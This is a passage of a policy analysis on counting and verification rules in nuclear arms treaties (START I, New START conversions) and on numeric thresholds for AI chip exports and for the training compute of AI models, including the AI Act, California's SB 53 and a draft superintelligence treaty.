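Russia's chief negotiator, Anatoly Antonov, recognised that there was no time to negotiate a ban and proposed counting the conventional warheads instead. The Americans could accept this, but according to Semenov they asked in return for limits of 1,500 warheads and 700 to 900 delivery vehicles, and for the exclusion of bombers and launchers that START I still counted although they no longer had a nuclear role. The treaty's final limits were close to these figures, and its conversion rules met much of the last request.

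The treaty did not ban long-range conventional strike weapons, but each conventional warhead on a ballistic missile took the place of a nuclear one. The White House nevertheless said that the treaty did not constrain American plans for long-range conventional strike. The Congressional Research Service judged that the substitution would have little effect on American nuclear forces, because the United States expected to deploy very few of these conventional warheads. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected most of the proposed amendments on prompt strike, missile defence and other concerns.

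Counting conventional warheads addressed one Russian fear, that the United States would exceed the limits by replacing them with nuclear ones. It did not reduce the danger that Russia would mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one, because the missile and its path would look the same on radar whether or not the warhead counted toward the 1,550 limit.

The rule also applied only to weapons that fitted the treaty's definitions. A weapon that a rocket boosts to high speed and then glides for most of its route might not count as a ballistic missile. The treaty let either side raise "new kinds" of strategic arms in the joint commission, but the United States said during the talks that a future non-nuclear weapon outside the definitions would not be a new kind. Under Russia's ratification law, however, such weapons should count, and the two sides should agree how to count them before either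 deployed them.

The treaty text favoured the United States on timing. A state deploying a disputed weapon had to try to settle the matter in the commission, but could deploy the weapon without waiting for an answer. A drafter who wants to count every version of a weapon therefore also needs a rule for designs not yet built, including whether the owner may deploy them during a dispute.

### Sorting cruise missiles by date of first test

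Air-launched cruise missiles needed a different rule because air forces use them in conventional wars. START I counted any long-range missile as nuclear if its type was first tested from a heavy bomber by 31 December 1988, even if it carried a conventional warhead. A conventional missile of a later type was exempt if it was "distinguishable" from nuclear ones, the same standard the treaty used for bomber variants.

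| First test of the type from a heavy bomber | Warhead | Distinguishable from nuclear missiles | How the missile counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1988 | Nuclear or conventional | Makes no difference | Nuclear |
| After 1988 | Nuclear | Makes no difference | Nuclear |
| After 1988 | Conventional | No | Nuclear |
| After 1988 | Conventional | Yes | Exempt |

The treaty listed two American missiles, the AGM-86B and the AGM-129, as existing nuclear types. If the US Air Force had put a conventional warhead in an AGM-86B, the missile would still have counted as nuclear. A bomber equipped only for such missiles would have counted as a nuclear cruise-missile bomber, usually with ten warheads attributed to it.

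The split by date probably reflects what engineers could still change. A state that had already built a large stock of one missile could not easily change the shape of the conventional ones, but it could much more easily build a visible difference into a missile it was still designing. The date also left little room for dispute, since either side could look up when a type had first flown.

The rule's weakness is that it treats equally harmless missiles differently because of their age. An air force that wants an exempt conventional missile has to develop a new type, even if an old airframe would suffice. This was tolerable for a treaty meant to last 15 years, because both sides would replace many of their missiles in that time.

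A cutoff date can also exempt a particular weapon. START I defined an air-launched cruise missile as a type that its owner had tested from an aircraft, or deployed on a bomber, after 31 December 1986. According to the American commentary, the United States chose that date to exclude the Tomahawk, a ship- and submarine-launched missile that it had tested from an aircraft before then. A negotiator should therefore check which existing weapons a proposed date would exempt before accepting it.

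### Exempting converted bombers and submarines

START I allowed a state to remove a nuclear bomber from the count by converting it for conventional weapons only. The state had to modify all the weapons bays and remove or modify the external attachment joints for nuclear weapons. The bomber changed category once the other side had inspected it, or after 20 days if no inspectors came.

Only a "non-modern" bomber qualified, meaning a type that had first reached an air base more than ten years earlier. A type first based in 1994, for example, could not qualify until 2004. The Soviet Union had said it feared the United States would keep advanced bombers such as the stealthy B-2 outside the limits by declaring them conventional. In September 1990, American negotiators stated that if either side deployed a modern bomber for conventional weapons only, the bomber would count as a nuclear bomber without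 long-range cruise missiles.

The ten-year rule delayed the exemption, which kept a state from building a new nuclear-capable force outside the limits while still allowing new uses for ageing aircraft. But a bomber's age does not show whether its conversion is genuine, and an old bomber is no harder to convert back than a new one.

During the New START negotiations, the United States had many delivery systems that START I still counted even though they no longer had a nuclear role. Its B-1B bombers no longer carried nuclear weapons, but it had not converted them under START I's procedures. It had also rebuilt four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, but START I counted each as if it still held 24 Trident missiles because the navy had left the missile compartments in place.

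New START made these items much easier to exempt, and the United States later converted other bombers and submarine tubes to meet the treaty's limits.

| Converted item | Number | Follow-up checks open to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| B-1B bombers | 94 | One inspection a year at one of two bases, of up to three aircraft |
| B-52H bombers | 41 | Up to two converted aircraft during an inspection of a base shared with nuclear B-52Hs |
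| Launch tubes on Trident submarines still carrying nuclear missiles | 56 (four on each of 14) | Inspections at submarine bases throughout the treaty's life |
| Cruise-missile submarines | 4 | Six inspections in all, no more than two of any one submarine |

The owner could convert a bomber by modifying its weapons bays and the external attachments for pylons, which hold weapons under the wings. It could instead modify all the internal and external launcher assemblies, or devise its own method. The Air Force began converting B-52Hs in 2015, but the Congressional Research Service found no public statement of what the Air Force had changed.

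For submarines, START I required the owner to remove the whole missile section or cut out the launch tubes along with the surrounding hull. Under New START, the owner could remove only the hatches, their outer fairings and the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube, or again devise its own method. The tube stayed in the submarine, next to others that still held nuclear missiles.

The owner had to exhibit the first converted item of each type. Each later item had to be available for inspection for 30 days, and a converted bomber could not fly during that time. If the owner used its own method, the other side could ask for a demonstration and raise questions in the joint commission, but could not veto the method or delay its use.

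These rules saved the United States a great deal of money and let it keep useful ships and aircraft. Trident submarines were built with 24 missile tubes each. Wolfe, testifying to the Senate Armed Services Committee about the navy's submarine missiles, said New START was the reason each submarine had 20 operational tubes.

### Whether the conversions could be undone

On 5 February 2018, the deadline for meeting New START's limits, Russia announced that it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were incapable of using nuclear weapons. It wanted assurance that the changes were permanent. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, think Russia's complaint about the bombers concerned electronic equipment in the weapons bays. An inspector can see that a connector is missing, but not whether the remaining circuits would work.

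The United States replied that its procedures were sufficient. Russian officials had wanted the matter settled before the treaty was extended in 2021, but Russia agreed to the extension without a solution.

The treaty supported each government on a different point. It required conversion to make an item incapable of using nuclear weapons, by a method whose results the other side could confirm, so Russia had good grounds to ask for better evidence. But the treaty did not require the change to be permanent. To eliminate a bomber, the owner had to cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint. The rules for conversion contained nothing comparable. They also let Russia inspect converted items repeatedly to check that nobody had converted them back, which would hardly have been necessary if conversion were permanent.

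Later American statements suggest that Russia was right about how easily the bombers could be restored. The Air Force estimated that making about 30 B-52s nuclear-capable again would cost $4.5 million, according to Defense News' *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024). That is about $150,000 per aircraft. Scappatura and Tanter quote an official in the B-52 programme who called the work "relatively easy", and a former B-52 pilot, Mark Gunzinger, who described the conversions as "a hedge against future uncertainty".

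A law that President Biden signed in December 2024 authorises the Air Force to restore the bombers' nuclear capability now that New START has expired. If the administration uses this authority, the work must finish by the end of 2029. After the treaty expired, the Air Force said it was ready to make the entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable if directed, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

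The active B-52 fleet has 46 nuclear-capable bombers and 30 converted ones. Ten more converted bombers are in long-term storage, and the Air Force lost another in an accident. Scappatura and Tanter calculate that restoring the 30 converted bombers in the active fleet would raise the number of cruise missiles the fleet could carry from 920 to 1,520, at 20 per aircraft.

That figure overstates the immediate change. Scappatura and Tanter also cite an estimate that the United States has only about 500 nuclear cruise missiles for its B-52s. The present 46 bombers could already carry all of them. Restoring the other 30 would let the Air Force spread them over more aircraft and bases, but would add no firepower until it had more missiles.

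The 56 submarine tubes would matter more if the navy could restore them and had missiles to fill them. Each Trident II can carry eight warheads, so 56 more missiles could carry 448. This possibility will diminish as the navy replaces its 14 Trident submarines with at least 12 new ones that have 16 tubes each.

### Cruise missiles at sea

Sea-launched cruise missiles were the hardest case because they are small, ships carry them out of sight, and the nuclear and conventional versions can look the same. In the late 1980s, senior American naval officers opposed including them in START. According to *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles* (Myers, 1989), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, the officers argued that nobody could estimate the Soviet stock with confidence, that inspectors could not tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones, and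 that a navy could secretly convert one kind into the other.

Myers, a navy lieutenant, examined satellites, data exchanges, inspections, monitors at factory gates, tags, seals and radiation detectors, and found no technical barrier to adequate verification. He advised the navy to defend the missiles by explaining their military value instead of calling a limit unverifiable. His view was reasonable because several of these methods could be combined. For example, monitors could seal each conventional missile as it left the factory, and inspectors could later check that the seal was intact.

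But a system like this requires access to ships, submarines and weapons depots, and it would miss any missile from an undeclared factory. A navy that wants to keep its operations secret may reject that access even if the equipment works. The two sides did not agree on a method, so they left these missiles outside START I's limits.

In 1991 each government instead made a political declaration alongside the treaty, pledging to announce each year how many nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 km it planned to deploy, and to keep the number at or below 880. Intelligence agencies could compare the declared figures with their own estimates, but the declarations gave no right to inspect a ship or missile if the two differed.

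This problem may return if the US navy puts a new nuclear cruise missile on its Virginia-class attack submarines, as it expects to, according to Exchange Monitor's *Lawmakers give Navy flexibility on sub procurements*. Other governments will then have to decide whether to treat each of these submarines as a possible nuclear launcher, and a declaration alone would give them little reason not to.

### Evidence that a conversion is real

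Conversion is most convincing when it destroys something that the nuclear mission needs and the owner cannot quickly replace. START I met this test by requiring a navy to cut out a submarine's missile section. New START's removal of hatches and gas generators was weaker evidence, because a navy could store the parts or make new ones. START I's rule would have forced the United States to scrap submarines that it wanted for conventional missions, so a drafter has to weigh greater certainty against the loss of such systems.

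When the owner wants to keep using the item, the other side should ask how long restoration would take and what it would cost. Restoration could be cheap but slow, since the owner might have few trained technicians or workshops. The owner could restore one aircraft as a demonstration while the other side timed the work. The owner could also destroy the removed parts and spares in front of inspectors, but that would not stop it from making more.

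Inspectors need to check a bomber's wiring as well as its racks and pylons. They could test whether the bay can still send the signals that a nuclear weapon requires. A full test might reveal secrets, so the two sides would probably have to jointly build a device that shows only whether the circuit works.

Even a good method needs repeated checks on items that the inspecting side chooses. Suppose the owner has secretly restored three of the 15 converted bombers at a base. Inspectors who pick two at random have about a 37 percent chance of choosing at least one of the three, and they will catch the violation only if they can recognise a restored bomber.

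A bomber's surroundings can also provide evidence of its role, because a nuclear mission requires nuclear weapons and a trained crew. New START generally barred a state from keeping nuclear and conventional bombers at the same base, which would have made nuclear activity at a conventional base suspicious. But it made an exception for converted bombers of a type that still had nuclear versions, and the United States used this exception for the B-52H. Nuclear storage and training are normal at a shared base, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether the converted aircraft have regained a nuclear role.

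## Setting export thresholds for AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has set numeric export thresholds for AI chips, the processors that developers use, often by the thousand, to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, writes the limits and needs no other government's agreement. It has changed the rules several times in four years, partly because Nvidia, the main American supplier, kept designing chips to fit the limits. The missile regime's thresholds of 300 km and 500 kg, by contrast, have stood since 1987.

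### What BIS measures

BIS has used four measurements at different times.

| Measurement | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length, summed over the chip's processing units |
| Performance density | TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Gigabytes per second into and out of the chip, leaving out its memory |
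| Memory bandwidth | Gigabytes per second between the chip and its working memory |

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so multiplying speed by bit length puts calculations at different bit lengths on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at more than one bit length, its highest score counts. The formula starts with a two because manufacturers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations.

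The score uses the chip's theoretical peak speed, which BIS takes from the manufacturer's brochure. It leaves out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, which can double the advertised figure.

The first version of the formula was ambiguous. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) based the bit length on the longest input or output of an operation. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results into a 32-bit total, so a literal reading would have doubled their scores, although BIS's own example used 16. Commenters pointed out that the score could be calculated in several ways, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) based the bit length only on the inputs.

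### The 2022 limits and the A800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it had a score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. A Category I missile likewise has to meet both a range and a payload threshold. Interconnect speed mattered because developers split the training of a large model among many chips, which constantly exchange results. If the links are slow, the chips spend time waiting.

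The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster interconnect. This is a test of inherent capability, so a seller could not avoid the rule by slowing a chip with software that the buyer might remove.

Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Within weeks the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a slower interconnect. In 2023 it offered them the H800, a version of its newer H100 modified in the same way. Nvidia's published figures show whether the first two rules covered the A800.

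1. The A800 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, already counting each multiply-and-add as two. Its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is above 4,800.
2. It exchanges 400 gigabytes per second with other AI chips and 64 with its host computer. The total of 464 is below 600.
3. The 2022 rule required both, so the A800 needed no licence.
4. The 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test. A TPP of 4,992 was then enough on its own, and the A800 needed a licence.
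5. It would also have failed the new density test. Its silicon measures 826 square millimetres, and 4,992 ÷ 826 is about 6.0, just above the limit of 5.92.

A missile's user can reduce its payload to increase its range, but slowing a chip's interconnect does not make the chip calculate faster. Chip designers can therefore set each parameter almost independently and lower whichever one the rule measures.

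### The 2023 revision

BIS replaced the two-part test with several combinations of processing performance and performance density, and a chip that met any one of them was controlled. It said it made the change because it had learned that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones.

| TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chips sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
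| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS |

For chips in the lower band, the exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*.

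The density test makes it harder for a buyer to assemble the power of one banned chip from several small ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,700 each add up to 5,100, but if each has 200 square millimetres of logic, its density is 8.5 and it needs a licence. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres to escape both bands, which is close to the largest piece of silicon that manufacturers can print at once. A supplier can still make such a chip, but only by wasting a lot of silicon. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 remain uncontrolled at any density, so buyers can still combine those.

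BIS exempted chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, mainly to avoid restricting gaming hardware. The word "marketed" makes part of the test depend on how the seller describes its product, a weakness shared by declared missile ranges.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the notice requirement could begin. If it uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, as most analysts believe, its density is about 2.9, which keeps it out of the other band too. Exporters had similarly built missiles with ranges of 280 and 290 km, just under the 300 km missile threshold.

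| Chip | TPP | Link to other AI chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

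Because the rules no longer included an interconnect test, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 also had more memory bandwidth than the H100, and no rule limited memory bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a trained model is answering users. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip has to read most or all of the model from memory. An H20 can read a 70-gigabyte model at most 57 times a second, and an H100 at most about 48 times. The H20 could therefore be faster for a single user, even though it has 15 percent of the H100's processing power. With many users at once, processing power matters more and the H100 is faster.

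In April 2025 the government closed this gap by letter. Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Three months later the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales.

### Opening the door to the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Trump administration had taken a similar approach to drones in 2020, when it kept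 the threshold but relaxed the restrictions on drones that crossed it.

The government seems to have based the new limits on existing products, whereas Nvidia had previously designed chips to stay within the limit. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, according to AMD's published figures. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, whose export the government had stopped nine months earlier.

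Two of the conditions improve on earlier practice. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, so BIS no longer relies only on the manufacturer's specifications. A chip is much easier to test than a missile, because a laboratory can run it at full speed without revealing anything to a rival. The rule also caps the total processing performance of a product sent to China at half of what American customers have received. If American customers have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 can go to China, and the limit rises with American sales.

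### Controlling the use of chips in data centres

All these rules applied to shipments, but a Chinese developer can use a chip without importing it by renting time on it in another country. BIS noted reports of this in 2023. It partly addressed the problem that November by requiring a licence for any buyer headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a Malaysian company could still buy chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

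A rule in force since 19 November 2026 applies a threshold to remote access to AI chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring such access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies computing power with a total TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H200s, to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

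Networked data centres that share work as a single system count together. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, even if the current owner took no part in the original sale. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also extended its ordinary licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on.

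The missile regime's 1993 intent rule was similar but set no numerical threshold. The chip rule gives data centres a figure they can calculate, though they have to know who ultimately owns each customer.

The new threshold limits computing power at any one time, not the total work a customer does. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. That cluster had a TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the threshold, and the job took around 57 days. A customer renting 750 equally powerful chips could finish it in about five months without the data centre needing a licence. A developer could also rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres, though it would then struggle to train one model across them.

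### Whether the thresholds slowed Chinese developers

People who argue that the controls failed usually cite DeepSeek, whose V3 model came close to the best American models of its time. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The H800 kept all of the H100's processing power, and Nvidia could sell it freely for months, so DeepSeek had most of what the controls were supposed to deny it. V3 is therefore a strong argument against the 2022 rule but a weaker one against chip controls in general.

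The limits still caused DeepSeek some difficulty. The company reported setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, although some of that work would have been needed even with faster links. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Chinese developers' use of foreign data centres can support either side of the debate over whether the controls work. It let them get around the controls, and the chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that they had exploited such loopholes for years. But companies would have had less reason to rent abroad if they could have got enough good chips at home.

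The controls probably delayed Chinese developers and raised their costs, but the early thresholds did not keep them from building strong models. Nobody can measure the delay precisely, because the developers also found more efficient methods that they might have found anyway.

### What Congress is considering

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from BIS. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*),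 but Congress has not yet passed the bill.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. H200 sales could continue case by case.

Within a year of becoming law, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip chips with a way to check whether they have been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March would allow this to be either software that verifies a chip's location or a programme of "periodic" visits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear arms control. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. Short notice matters somewhat less for chips because auditors are looking for missing chips rather than extra warheads, but an owner with enough warning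 could still borrow chips to fill the gaps.

A ban written into law would also be harder to loosen. The administration opened the way for H200 sales with a rule that took effect on the day BIS published it. To allow Blackwell sales during the 18 months, the administration would need Congress to change the law, unless the final text lets the president waive the ban.

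## Setting a threshold for AI models

Chip thresholds are based on how fast a processor can calculate, but most laws on AI models use training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a one followed by 25 zeros, and several American states use 10^26. A developer can work out a model's training compute before the model exists. But the same amount of compute tends to produce a more capable model every year, so a fixed compute threshold comes to represent a higher level of capability over time, unlike a 300 km threshold for missile range, which keeps its meaning.

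### Estimating training compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Its training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The factor of six covers two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

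Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens.

1. Each token requires 6 × 400 billion, or 2.4 trillion, operations.
2. Multiplying by 15 trillion tokens gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.
3. The model is above the European threshold and below the American one.

A developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 16,000 Nvidia H100s running for 66 days at 40 percent of their peak speed would also perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

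The short formula can mislead for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. With all 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The lower figure is right because the rule counts operations performed. The higher figure is also more than the hardware could have supplied, since 2.8 million chip-hours at full speed on 8-bit numbers provide only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

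The Commission also requires developers to count the operations used for fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and for generating private training data, even data they later discard. They may leave out safety tests and failed experiments. Their estimates need only be accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model whose true total was 1.17 × 10^25, above the threshold.

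### Thresholds in current law

The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale threats to health, safety, security or society. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It can know this before training starts, because developers reserve their chips in advance. With the notice, the developer can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, since the model would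 still need those safeguards.

According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

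California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act originally identified large developers by how much they spent on compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version adopts California's revenue test. Illinois and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives follow the same approach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws for three years.

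| Rule | Training compute | Further condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Developer can rebut; Commission can designate smaller models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the strictest duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Same revenue test | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | Over 10^26 | Developers had to report to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
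| US AI Diffusion Framework | Over 10^26 | Controlled exports of some models | Government announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |

The American figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the figure. That seems right, because it marked the next generation of models rather than a measured level of danger. The states kept the figure after the federal rules ended.

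### A draft treaty with lower limits

The laws let developers train models above the threshold but attach duties to those models. A treaty meant to stop dangerous models from being built would have to ban models above a threshold, and negotiators would have to set that threshold without knowing at what level models become dangerous.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans until researchers can make it safe.

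| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Permitted training with more than 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor |

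The cluster limit helps enforce the compute limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Training a banned model from scratch on an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size would therefore be slow.

The same 16 chips would break the limit on existing models much sooner. They would perform 10^23 operations in 73 days, and developers have already released the weights (the trained parameters) of many powerful models for anyone to download. If the limit on existing models matters as much as the first limit, the cluster limit is probably too high.

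Other proposals use very different numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds, with bans starting at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold range is much wider than that of the 1983 estimate behind the 500 kg missile threshold, which spanned a factor of about two.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

A missile that could carry 500 kg to 300 km in 1987 can do the same today. Compute is a less stable proxy for an AI model's capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation.

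Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The estimate predates most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the current rate could be quite different.

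Developers have also been training larger models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that training compute for the leading systems doubles about every six months, or grows fourfold a year. If both trends continued, a threshold set at the level of the largest models would become outdated as follows.

| Years after setting 10^25 | Compute for the same capability | Compute of the largest models |
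|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

The threshold has to fall every year if the rule is meant to guard against a fixed level of danger, and rise every year if it is meant to cover the most advanced models. After three years, the figures in the two columns differ by a factor of about 1,700. Drafters therefore have to decide the rule's purpose before they can tell whether its threshold is out of date.

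The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold of 10^25 FLOP should probably rise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP. Without a revision, a rule meant for a few exceptional models will cover a large part of the industry.

The draft treaty has the opposite problem. Its ban starts at a third of the compute that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. If training efficiency triples each year, that margin lasts about a year, and another invention like the transformer would eliminate it at once. They therefore propose banning research into better training methods as well. The research ban makes their compute limit more coherent, but it is far more intrusive than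 anything in the missile agreements, which mainly restricted testing, production and deployment.

Another possibility is to limit "effective compute", described in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the training method. If efficiency triples each year, as estimated, a 10^25 FLOP run carried out three years from now would count as 2.7 × 10^26. Effective compute would track danger better than the number of operations alone, but governments would have to agree on a multiplier for each method, and developers keep their best methods secret.

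### Copying a larger model

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer build a highly capable model without doing a large training run itself. The Commission's method of counting compute excludes most of what was used to train the stronger model.

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the first example writes a trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model has 30 billion parameters and trains on ten trillion tokens, including the generated ones, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. Its total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the European threshold. The guidelines exclude the larger model's own training, which would bring the total to 3.9 × 10^25.

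The exclusion makes practical sense because a developer who distils a rival's model may not know how much compute went into it, and one large model could be distilled into thousands of small ones, many of them harmless. But the exclusion also means that two models with similar abilities can fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one was distilled from the other.

New York's original law covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, but the 2026 amendments removed the clause. The European Commission can still designate a distilled model if it finds the model powerful enough.

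### Trading training for use

A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more computation on each answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens working through a problem before it replies. A developer can therefore train a model less and make up for it by using more computation per answer, much as a missile's owner can reduce its payload to gain range.

Suppose that on some task, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 5 × 10^25 if it writes 100,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000. If the smaller model has 100 billion parameters, each long answer takes about 2 × 10^16 operations. Training the smaller model takes 4.5 × 10^25 fewer operations, and the extra computation for long answers would not offset that saving until the model had given more than two billion of them.

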